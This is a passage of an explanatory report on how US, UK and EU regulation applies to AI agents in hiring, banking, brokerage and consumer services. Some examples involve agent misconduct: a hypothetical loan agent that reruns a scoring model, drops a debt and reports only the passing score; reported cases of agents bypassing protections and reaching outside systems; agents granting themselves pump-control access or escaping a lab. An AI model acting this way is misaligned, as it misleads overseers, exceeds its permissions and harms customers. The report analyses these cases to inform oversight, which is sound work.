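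The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 100 of the 460 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the chain would need 50 hours of qualified staff time. Under the August draft, it would have to prove with specific evidence that providing these reviews was unreasonable, based on factors such as its size, the cost and the harm to the applicant. The draft presumes that review is reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. Rejection for one warehouse job probably does not meet that standard.

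Even when a review takes place, it may be fairly limited. In another of the August draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was too low and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. Such a review would do little for an applicant who thinks the cut-off is unreasonable. The example gives some support to the privacy group EPIC, which complained at the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers avoid responsibility for harm.

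### Enforcement by one office

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's duties on notice, records, explanations and review. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law. If the attorney general thinks the business can fix the violation, the office must send a notice and allow 60 days to fix it before taking action, unless it can show that the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires at the start of 2030. Individuals get no new right to sue, but they keep their existing claims, including those for discrimination.

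An applicant whose employer ignores her request for review therefore depends on one office to act. The legislature gave that office $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. The office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. As Crenshaw points out, that statement is not binding, so a careless employer has no guarantee of leniency. But with so little extra staff, the office is unlikely to pursue many isolated failures. In California, a complainant can approach two public enforcers, although neither has to take up her case.

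### Agents outside both sets of rules

Both states regulate decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan, which leaves out much of what agents do. A purchasing agent that orders 50,000 kettles instead of 5,000 may ruin a shop, but it has not made a significant decision under these rules. Nor has a coding agent that deletes a customer database. If a coding agent writes software that ranks job applicants, the employer's use of that software may fall under the rules, but writing it does not.

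Neither state's rules cover the refund agent from the earlier examples. It makes decisions about people and uses their personal data, but a refund for a kettle does not fall under any of the regulated subjects. That could change if the shop gave the agent another job, such as deciding which customers may pay in instalments. Colorado's August draft expressly includes instalment plans among financial services.

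California's rules can also cover purchasing. StateScoop lists independent contracting opportunities among the significant decisions, so an agent's rejection of a freelance photographer might count. The same rejection would fall outside Colorado's employment category, which requires a possible employer-employee relationship. Colorado also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so its law might not cover an agent that locks someone out of a bank account on suspicion of fraud, even if the suspicion is wrong.

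Even where these rules apply, they cover only part of an agent's work. For example, the retail chain's agent might reject all 460 applicants fairly and then email their files to a stranger. Data protection law may punish the leak, but neither state's automated decision rules require the chain to monitor what the agent does after it decides, or to be able to stop it.

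## US financial regulators on agents in banks and brokerages

Bank and brokerage supervisors can examine a system before it harms anyone, which state attorneys general generally cannot do under consumer law. In December 2025, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerages, published a report that described the risks of AI agents and reminded firms that its existing rules still applied. In April 2026, the federal bank regulators revised their guidance on models but left agents out of it. Neither document creates a duty, so the oversight that banks and brokerages must provide comes from older laws and rules.

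### What the bank guidance asks for

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance together on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2 and the OCC's is Bulletin 2026-13. Both replace guidance from 2011 on "model risk", the potential for financial harm from decisions that rely on a model's output.

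The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This includes a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default, but not a spreadsheet that adds up the borrower's debts or software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories.

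The care a model needs depends on how much business relies on it and what the bank uses it for. A formula behind $4 billion of loans needs far more scrutiny than one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch. For the important models, the agencies describe sound practice from design to retirement. A bank normally validates a model before first using it, which includes checking its assumptions and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. If the model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 6% did, the bank would consider recalibrating or rebuilding it. Once the model is in use, the bank keeps monitoring it in case the bank's customers, products or data change.

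The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's builders and have enough standing to get the model changed. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models. The agencies expect banks to test models they buy, even if the supplier withholds the code.

However, the agencies state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

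### Why agents are outside it

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from scope as "novel and rapidly evolving", and give no other reason. Other machine-learning models remain covered.

The agencies could have made a better case for leaving agents out. Their validation method relies on comparing estimates with outcomes, but an agent that drafts a letter does not produce an estimate. It may also respond differently to the same request, and its supplier may replace the underlying model before the bank has finished testing the old one. These are good reasons to adapt the method but weaker reasons to exclude agents altogether, because a bank can list its agents and have independent experts test them however quickly the technology changes.

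The same footnote tells banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to decide what controls an excluded tool needs. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents are still subject to the general expectations for banks. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, calls the footnote "not a reprieve".

The binding duties are in the law. Regulators can act against a bank that breaks the law or engages in an "unsafe or unsound" practice, roughly one that exposes the bank to an abnormal risk of loss. Laws on fair lending, privacy and consumer protection apply whether or not the bank uses an agent.

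The OCC promised in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. As of July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

### A loan agent under the guidance

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets uses an agent to process personal loans. The agent collects an applicant's payslips and bank statements, works out her income and debts, and sends the figures to the bank's credit-scoring model, a conventional statistical formula that estimates her chance of default. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 8%. The agent then drafts a decision with reasons, and a loan officer signs it.

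| Step | Inside the April guidance? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent gathers documents and works out income and debts | No | The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI |
| The scoring model estimates the chance of default | Yes | It is a conventional statistical model |
| Software compares the estimate with the 8% limit | Probably not by itself | It applies a fixed rule, although the bank's choice of limit may depend on the model |
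| The agent drafts the decision and the reasons | No | The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI |
| The loan officer signs or changes the draft | No | The officer is not a model, although the guidance does discuss how people use a model's output |

Now suppose the applicant earns $2,500 every two weeks, or about $5,400 a month, and the agent records $2,500 as her monthly income. The scoring model returns an 11% chance of default instead of 5%, and the bank rejects her application. The model worked correctly, but the agent gave it the wrong income.

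The guidance still has some relevance to this error even though it excludes the agent. The agencies treat the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk, and they want monitoring to account for changes in data. A bank that validated its scoring model on figures entered by staff therefore has good reason to test it again on figures extracted by an agent. To find this error, the bank would have to check a sample of the agent's figures against the original payslips. Comparing predictions with outcomes would miss it, because the bank can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

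Other errors would not show up in the scoring model. An agent told to complete as many applications as possible might call the model three times, leave out one of the applicant's debts on the third try, and report only the passing score. Each score would be correct for the figures supplied. The bank would need a record of every call the agent made to find the problem, and the guidance neither requires nor recommends one.

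The draft letter can also break the law by giving the wrong reason for a refusal. For example, the agent might write that the applicant's income was too low when her score was poor because her credit cards were close to their limits. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, even though the guidance excludes agents. Massachusetts accused the student lender Earnest of a similar failure and blamed it partly on a drop-down menu. An agent can write a more convincing wrong reason than a menu can, so the loan officer needs to compare the letter with the factors that lowered the score.

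The boundary also gives the bank an incentive to drop its scoring formula and let the agent's language model judge the risk. The whole process would then fall outside the guidance, even though the new method would probably be harder to test and explain. Fair-lending law would still make the switch dangerous.

The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, so even for the scoring model, examiners now have only the general principles. At a bank with $5 billion in assets, those principles would usually not be aimed at the scoring model either, unless the bank relied unusually heavily on models.

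### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI, a term it adopted from a recent executive order. According to a footnote in the framework, the April guidance covers conventional models, while the new framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic ones, including those that help decide who gets credit.

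The OCC (2026) suggests in the framework that a bank could apply stricter controls as the consequences of an agent's failure grow, giving less weight to the agent's technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By this reasoning, the loan agent would need tighter controls if the bank let it send out the money as well as draft the decision.

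According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), before deploying an agent, a bank may document its purpose, the data and systems it can reach, the actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. A loan officer who signs each decision is in the loop. Staff would be on the loop if the bank let the agent approve loans under $2,000 while they watched a dashboard with a stop button. For more autonomous uses, a bank may also test how it would detect a failure, suspend the agent and remedy any harm to customers.

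These suggestions cover much of what oversight of an agent could involve, but they are worded with "may" and "could", so they create no duties. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves. Banks still have good reason to read it, because it lists what an examiner might ask about. But an examiner who finds that nobody documented the loan agent's permissions cannot treat the omission as a breach of the framework.

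Regulators were also asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

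### Room for innovation or a gap in supervision

Supporters of the exclusion can argue that it spares banks from putting agents through tests designed for statistical formulas. A bank that had to validate every new version of a language model with those tests might never deploy an agent, even one that would catch fraud or process loans faster. The OCC supports adoption and argues that, with adequate controls, these tools can strengthen risk management and widen access to financial services. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adds in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools for making sure such systems operate safely.

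Critics say the most autonomous systems receive the least specific guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers must resolve many concerns about agents on their own. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts the exclusion with the September letter in which 26 attorneys general asked Congress for binding federal rules on AI.

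The April guidance would not have been enforceable even if it had covered agents, so excluding them removed no legal duty. But banks lost a shared description of good practice that examiners could have used to discuss agents with them before anything went wrong. The OCC's framework restores much of that description for the banks it supervises.

A separate OCC policy change may matter more. "Matters requiring attention", the formal criticisms that examiners give banks to fix, now focus on problems that materially affect safety, soundness or legal compliance, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. If an examiner found that the loan agent keeps no record of its calls to the scoring model, but nobody had yet lost money, the examiner might struggle to show that this is serious enough for a formal criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged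 To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap such policies because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

In the same month, however, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. Banks also face new state requirements, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Face a Patchwork of AI Rules as Washington Pushes Adoption* (2026), so looser federal supervision does not necessarily leave them with fewer rules.

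### FINRA's report and FINRA's rules

FINRA is a private body that regulates its member firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its rules bind those firms, and it can fine, suspend or expel them, but its annual oversight report is not binding. The edition published on 9 December 2025 was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

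FINRA warns in *GenAI*, its report's section on generative AI, that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, or misuse sensitive data. Their multi-step reasoning can make results hard to trace, and a badly designed reward can lead them to make decisions that hurt investors. FINRA says firms "may wish to consider" how to monitor an agent's access, track its actions, restrict what it can do, and decide where a person should step in. It says in the introduction that the report creates no new requirements and that firms need not adopt practices beyond those in existing law and rules.

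One of those existing rules is Rule 3110, which requires a brokerage to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. FINRA applies its rules the same way regardless of the technology a firm uses. Rule 3110 comes closer to a general oversight requirement than anything in consumer protection law, because a firm can breach it before any customer loses money. If a brokerage let an agent answer clients' questions about risky loans and assigned nobody to check its answers, FINRA could bring a case for the lack of supervision alone.

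The meaning of "reasonably designed" may change when an agent does the work. In its January 2026 blog post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA observes that agents lack employees' tacit knowledge and may lack the predictability that traditional supervision relies on. A manager who reads a few of a broker's emails each week can assume the rest are broadly similar, but a software update might change all of an agent's messages overnight. The firm may therefore need to check more of them whenever the model changes.

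FINRA and SEC rules also require brokerages to preserve their business communications. *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms' use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025) explains that a chatbot's output can count as a business communication. The type of communication depends on who receives it. An agent's message to a single client is normally correspondence, which the firm must keep and supervise. The same message to 500 ordinary investors is a retail communication, which a qualified supervisor must usually approve before it is sent.

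These rules clearly cover the message that a client receives, but it is much less clear that they cover the steps the agent took to write it. FINRA suggests, as a possible practice, that firms store prompts and outputs and record which model version they used. A brokerage could therefore keep every required message and still be unable to explain why its agent sent a particular message.

FINRA's next report, published on 7 December 2026, was more specific. A quarter of its member firms had told FINRA that they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). FINRA's suggested safeguards for agents now include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, narrow access to systems, and no access to those that trade, make payments or change accounts. Under these limits,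 an agent could prepare a transfer for a client, but an employee would have to carry it out. A firm may give its agent more power, but if something goes wrong, it will have to explain why its supervision was still reasonable, and the examiner can compare that supervision with FINRA's list.

In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC Chairman Paul Atkins for the agency's view of AI agents that trade or give investment advice, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. They also raised questions about brokerages' responsibilities and AI developers' accountability. Supervision becomes especially difficult if customers connect their own agents, because the brokerage did not choose the agent, cannot see its instructions and may know only that an order has arrived.

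## British regulators on personal and business agents

British regulators also expect customers to send their own agents, and they spent the autumn of 2026 preparing for the UK launch of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. Parliament has passed no statute on AI agents, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, plans no extra rules for AI. But the regulators became much firmer during the year. In March, the DRCF, through which four of them cooperate, published its paper on agents to encourage debate. By late November, the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) were warning companies that they would use their powers if necessary.

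Those powers come from general laws.

| Regulator | Main binding law | Who must comply | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMA | Consumer Rights Act 2015; Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Businesses that deal with consumers | £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Information Commission, still known as the ICO | UK GDPR; Data Protection Act 2018 | Organisations that handle personal data | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
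| FCA | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, and the FCA's own rules | Authorised financial firms, and anyone who does regulated business without authorisation | No fixed limit |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Social media, search and some other online services | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

Ofcom, the communications regulator, has the smallest role here. An agent that searches many websites might count as a search service under the Online Safety Act, but a shop's refund agent would not.

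### Business agents under consumer law

The CMA published its guidance for businesses on 9 March and revised it on 30 October. The March version holds a business responsible for an agent just as it is for an employee, and gives advice on disclosure, training, monitoring and correction.

The CMA says a business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. It does not ask businesses to label every agent. A customer asking when a kettle will arrive probably doesn't care whether AI is answering, but if "Emma from our kitchen team" recommends a £900 oven, the customer may trust the advice more because she assumes that Emma has cooked with it. The CMA also warns against overstating what AI does, so a shop that presents a simple scripted chatbot as an intelligent personal shopper could mislead people.

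The CMA uses "training" to mean choosing an agent's data, writing its prompts and testing it before use, which a shop can do without building a model. If a supplier has done this work, the shop should check it. For example, a shop could test its refund agent on the case of a customer who changes her mind about a working kettle 10 days after delivery. Online buyers normally have 14 days after delivery to cancel without giving a reason, so if the agent replies that only faulty goods can be returned, the shop has found the problem before it affects anyone.

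The CMA asks for "a human in the loop, actively checking" that the agent makes correct decisions. Its worked examples only call for regular review of the agent's work, so the CMA, unlike the OCC, does not seem to mean approval before every action. A shop could probably let its agent pay refunds immediately and check a sample every week, though the CMA does not suggest a sample size.

Businesses need this review to correct problems, since customers can't always see that something is wrong. In one of the CMA's examples, a marketing agent fails to make social media influencers label their paid endorsements. Customers who don't know the influencers were paid have no reason to complain, so the business has to find the fault itself.

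A business can ignore this advice without breaking the law, but the 2024 Act sets a standard that is fairly close to an oversight duty. A practice is unfair if it falls below the skill and care that people can reasonably expect of a trader and is likely to make the average consumer decide differently. A shop does not breach the Act just by failing to test its refund agent, but if the agent talks customers out of valid claims, the CMA could use the lack of testing as evidence of poor care.

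The same Act lets the CMA decide for itself whether a business has broken consumer law and then fine it, subject to appeal. Previously it had to persuade a court. The maximum fine for a shop with a worldwide turnover of £60 million is £6 million.

### Personal agents and the launch of Muse

Unlike a refund agent, which works for the shop, a personal agent works for the customer, but a third company designs it, sets its defaults and writes its terms. The four regulators issued a joint statement on personal agents on 30 October and wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers on 16 November about their joint work and what they expect of firms that bring these products to market (DRCF, 2026).

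In the letter, quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), the regulators complained that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". They credited some firms with coming forward early, and asked companies to talk to them "early and openly".

Most companies have no legal duty to notify or consult a regulator before launching an agent. An FCA-authorised financial firm must tell the FCA anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know. Under data protection law, a company must consult the ICO in advance if its planned use of personal data carries a high risk that it cannot reduce. A technology company can fall outside both rules if it needs no financial authorisation and believes it has dealt with the privacy risks. Many suppliers of personal agents will probably think they meet both conditions.

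Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) wrote that a supplier must make people aware of an agent's risks and limits when they sign up and, as they use it, must explain the effect of giving it more access or autonomy. The statement also says that users must be able to control the agent easily, and that the terms must match the marketing and not surprise users about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

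Suppose a company advertises an agent that "checks with you before it spends". A user asks it to find a cheap kettle. The default setting lets the agent spend up to £20 without asking, so it joins a shop's £4.99-a-month membership scheme to get £10 off. The user could have changed the setting, which is mentioned in paragraph 31 of the terms, but the company still has a problem because its advertisement does not describe how the product works.

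The shop may also have broken consumer law if its checkout page hid the monthly charge. But the legal test is what the average consumer would have understood from the page, and in this case only an agent read it. The shop might argue that the page misled nobody because software can read small print. The CMA might answer that the customer still ended up with a subscription she did not want. No British court appears to have decided how the test works when an agent reads the page. Who has to pay for the unwanted membership is a separate question.

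Meta had told the CMA about its plans several weeks before the launch and, after discussions, made its terms fairer. The CMA's statement does not mention a formal undertaking. The CMA could fine Meta for breaking an undertaking, but without one, if Meta later made its terms less fair, the CMA would have to show that the new terms were themselves unlawful.

Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The ICO can send a company a formal notice requiring it to provide information, and knowingly giving a false answer is a crime. Neither the obligation to answer nor the criminal penalty applies to a voluntary scheme. But the scheme gives the ICO regular information about the product and users' feedback while Meta is still developing it, whereas the ICO has to know what to ask for in a notice. If Meta stopped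 reporting, the ICO would probably send one.

The ICO told Meta before the launch that both users and "the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. This is harder to achieve for the wider public. If a woman lets a personal agent read her inbox, it will read messages from her sister, her landlord and her doctor. None of them accepted the supplier's terms or saw its settings page and, unlike her, they can't withdraw the agent's access.

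The CMA and its partners have set up an online form where people can describe their experience of Muse and other agents. These reports could lead to an investigation, as complaints to an American attorney general can.

Loosemore mainly criticises ministers, pointing out that no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services on behalf of citizens. An agent that fills in a benefits claim wrongly could cost its user far more than an unwanted membership. Consumer law might help the user against the agent's supplier, but it would not determine whether the benefits office should accept a claim from an agent or how it should let the user correct one.

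### Banks, insurers and their senior managers

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published the day Muse launched, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance whether the firm built an agent or bought it. The firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks this creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress.

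The reference to senior managers has legal force. UK rules require firms to record what each senior manager is responsible for. If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can fine or ban the manager, provided it shows that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

Suppose a bank's agent moves customers' savings to whichever account pays the most interest. It ignores the charge for leaving a fixed-term account early, and 3,000 customers lose £200 each. The bank will have to deal with the £600,000 loss, but the FCA can also ask the head of savings what she did to prevent it. She could not simply blame the supplier. She would be in a much better position if she had seen test results for early withdrawals, limited the agent's transfers and made sure somebody could stop the agent the same day. The law does not list these precautions, but managers have good reason to insist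 on them because their careers are at risk.

Firms that serve ordinary customers must also follow the Consumer Duty, a set of binding FCA rules. They must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and help them pursue their financial goals. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing requirements cover governance, monitoring customers' outcomes and putting problems right. Unlike the kettle shop, a bank therefore has a standing duty to monitor, as an American brokerage does under FINRA's supervision rule.

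The FCA has been adding practical examples for firms. Its guide to good and poor practice, *AI in financial services* (2026), last updated on 1 December, draws on its supervision and on programmes in which it helps firms test AI. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes approving every transaction, which would make the agent an assistant on the DRCF's scale, and letting it act within limits set in advance, which would make it an operator.

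Firms must also prepare for agents they did not choose. According to Albu, the FCA wants them to work out how they will know they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and where the customer can get help. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs at all.

A bank that blocked every agent from its customers' accounts would prevent some mistaken payments and fraud, but it would also stop customers from using a service they had chosen, possibly one that competes with the bank's own. Whether the bank can block an agent depends on how the agent gets access. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank can refuse access to an authorised provider acting with the customer's consent only if it has good evidence of a risk of unauthorised or fraudulent access. This protection does not cover an unauthorised agent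 that logs in with the customer's password.

### Technology companies that drift into finance

A company that carries on regulated financial business in the UK without authorisation commits a crime. The FCA stresses that a company cannot avoid this requirement by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides which activities need authorisation. These may include payment services, financial advice, financial promotions and credit broking.

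An app that lists loan rates might need no authorisation. If a later version compares the user's options, fills in an application and sends it to a lender, the company behind the app may become a credit broker. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the FCA's concern that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity".

General-purpose agents make the boundary of financial regulation especially hard to monitor. The supplier of a traditional loan app knows when it adds an application form. A personal agent that can browse the web and fill in forms may be able to apply for a loan as soon as a user asks, even if the supplier never planned a loan feature. To stay outside financial regulation, the supplier has to find out what its agent can do and block some of those functions. A disclaimer is unlikely to be enough if the agent then submits the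 application. The FCA expects operational safeguards to back up disclaimers, and it will keep assessing agents as they change.

The FCA also directs companies to its advice service for firms considering an application and to its AI Lab, where they can develop and test products. It plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and policymakers. Its board has asked Sheldon Mills, one of the FCA's executive directors, to review how AI could change retail finance. The FCA expects that firms and consumers will probably let AI start transactions and carry out decisions within agreed limits, so it will probably ask more questions about agents.

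### Data protection and the planned code

The ICO began asking developers about agents in the autumn. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some of the reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face's. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

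The ICO has made enquiries but has not announced a formal investigation into the escapes. Its powers depend on whether an agent handled personal data. Data protection law would not cover an agent that stole only the answers to a software test, but it could apply if the agent also copied a file of users' names and email addresses.

On 8 October, the ICO also announced that ten developers had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data. Most of the changes concern how developers explain their use of people's information and how people can exercise their rights. On the same day, the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, advises businesses that they are mostly responsible for an agent, rather than the company that built it. That is a fair summary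 for a shop that decides what its refund agent does with customers' details. But if the supplier uses those details to train its own models, it takes on responsibilities of its own.

Data protection law already imposes some of the duties that consumer law lacks. If no human is meaningfully involved in a company's significant decision about someone, the company must tell the person about the decision, let them challenge it, and let them have a human intervene. Companies must also report incidents. If the refund agent emails a customer's bank details to a stranger, the shop normally has 72 hours after learning of the leak to tell the ICO, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

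The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In November, its advertising report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the ICO's guidance on these subjects as forthcoming. A statutory code carries more weight than ordinary guidance. Ministers must lay it before Parliament, and either House can reject it within 40 days. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, breaking a code does not by itself make anyone liable, but courts, tribunals and the ICO, when it enforces the law, must take any relevant provision into account.

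For example, the code might tell companies to log every time an agent opens a customer's file. The ICO could not fine a shop just for keeping no log. But if the agent leaked 8,000 files and the shop could not tell which ones, a tribunal deciding whether the shop's security was adequate would have to consider the code's advice on logging. The shop could still argue that it had protected the files in another way. The tribunal would not have to consider any provision that came into force after the leak, because its duty covers only the time when a provision is in force.

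### Agents in essential services

Since 2018, the Network and Information Systems Regulations have covered companies that run essential services, such as water, energy and transport. These companies must notify their regulator within 72 hours if an incident affecting their computer systems has a significant impact on the continuity of the service. The duty applies whether a hacker, an employee or an agent caused the incident.

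Suppose a water company lets an agent schedule its pumps to save electricity. If the agent shuts down a pumping station and 40,000 homes lose water for a day, the company clearly has to report it. If the agent gives itself access to the pump controls and an engineer stops it before the supply falls, the company may not have to report it, although this second event is the more useful warning.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, partly closes this gap. As introduced, it extended reporting to incidents likely to have a significant impact, with a first notice due within 24 hours and a full one within 72. The company might still not have to report the second event if it could show that, because of the engineer's quick action, serious disruption was never likely. Like the 2018 rules, the bill covered the security of essential systems, so it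 did not create a general duty to report an agent's misconduct.

### No agent case so far

None of the four regulators appears to have fined a company over an AI agent. The closest outcomes are that Meta changed its terms and agreed to report to the ICO. The ICO is formally investigating xAI's Grok, but Grok is a chatbot, not an agent.

The approach lets regulators act quickly. The CMA could press Meta for fairer terms before any British consumer had signed up, because it did not have to wait for Parliament to define an agent. A dedicated statute would not necessarily have been clearer, since judges and regulators would have to interpret it too. Colorado's law on automated decisions, for example, depends on phrases such as "commercially reasonable".

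But without a decided case, businesses have to guess how much oversight is enough. A shop that checks 1% of its agent's refusals can't tell whether the CMA would call that reasonable care. Regulators also tend to settle matters through private discussion. Meta presumably knows which of its terms the CMA considered unfair, but the CMA's statement does not describe the changes, so a smaller company about to launch a rival agent can learn little from them. According to a summary by the law firm Ashurst, the DRCF's March paper acknowledges that the growing difference between the British and EU systems will significantly affect how companies operating in both plan their compliance.

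Some harmful conduct is also outside the remit of all four regulators. If a purchasing agent ruins a small manufacturer by ordering ten times too much steel, consumer law does not protect the manufacturer, and the order may involve no personal data. Another example is a test agent that escapes from a laboratory in London and breaks into another company's servers, if it touches no personal data and disrupts no essential service. The agent's British developer would probably not have to report the break-in to any of the four regulators.

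## The EU AI Act applied to agents

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a general statute on AI. The EU AI Act will require some companies to keep automatic logs, build in a way to stop an AI system and assign a competent person to oversee it. A company can breach these duties even if its agent never harms anyone. But the duties cover only "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, and in July 2026 the EU postponed them until at least December 2027. Until then, agents in the EU fall mainly under transparency rules, rules on the models they run on, and data protection law.

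### Models, uses and transparency

The Act regulates "AI systems", which it defines as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent meets every part of this definition, although the Act has no separate category for agents. The phrase "Agentic AI" first appeared in the Act in July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) added it to a list of codes showing which technologies an outside assessor is qualified to check. Its inclusion gives developers and deployers no extra duties.

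Most agents run on a general-purpose model, which the Act regulates separately from the agent. The model's developer must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, the developer must also test the model for serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission, can extend the same duties to other models, and Nannini and colleagues report that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it does so. A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model takes on these duties only if it retrains the model heavily, and the Commission's non-binding guidelines set the threshold at a third of the original training compute.

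An agent is high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education or critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

Whatever the agent's risk level, the Act's transparency rules require the developer to make sure that people dealing directly with the agent know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The agent's text, images and audio generally need a marking that other software can detect. The Act also bans a few practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. The AI Office considers these two bans particularly relevant to agents.

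### From booking travel to ranking applicants

Suppose a French company gives its managers an AI agent that can read email, browse the web and make payments. The head of personnel asks it to arrange her trip to a trade fair in Milan. The agent compares trains, picks a hotel, pays for the trip and emails the hotel about her late arrival. Under the AI Act, this task raises only transparency duties, mainly that the receptionist who reads the email should know it came from AI.

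The next day she forwards 300 applications for a warehouse job and asks the agent to rank them and reject all but 20. The software is the same, but ranking job applicants is on the Act's high-risk list. She then asks the agent to book train tickets for the 20 interviewees, which is not a high-risk task by itself.

A recruiter could not take an applicant-ranking system out of the high-risk category by carefully reviewing every application, as she could under California's rules, because the category depends mainly on the system's purpose. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, so an agent that only filed applications by date might be exempt. But the exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated evaluation of people's characteristics, and ranking applicants is almost certainly profiling.

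Responsibility may also move from the developer to the company using the agent. The Act gives most duties to the "provider", the company that puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, which is usually the developer. If the developer sold the agent for office work and the furniture company turns it into a recruitment tool, the furniture company becomes the provider. It would then need to assess the system's risks, write technical documentation and complete the checks the Act requires before use.

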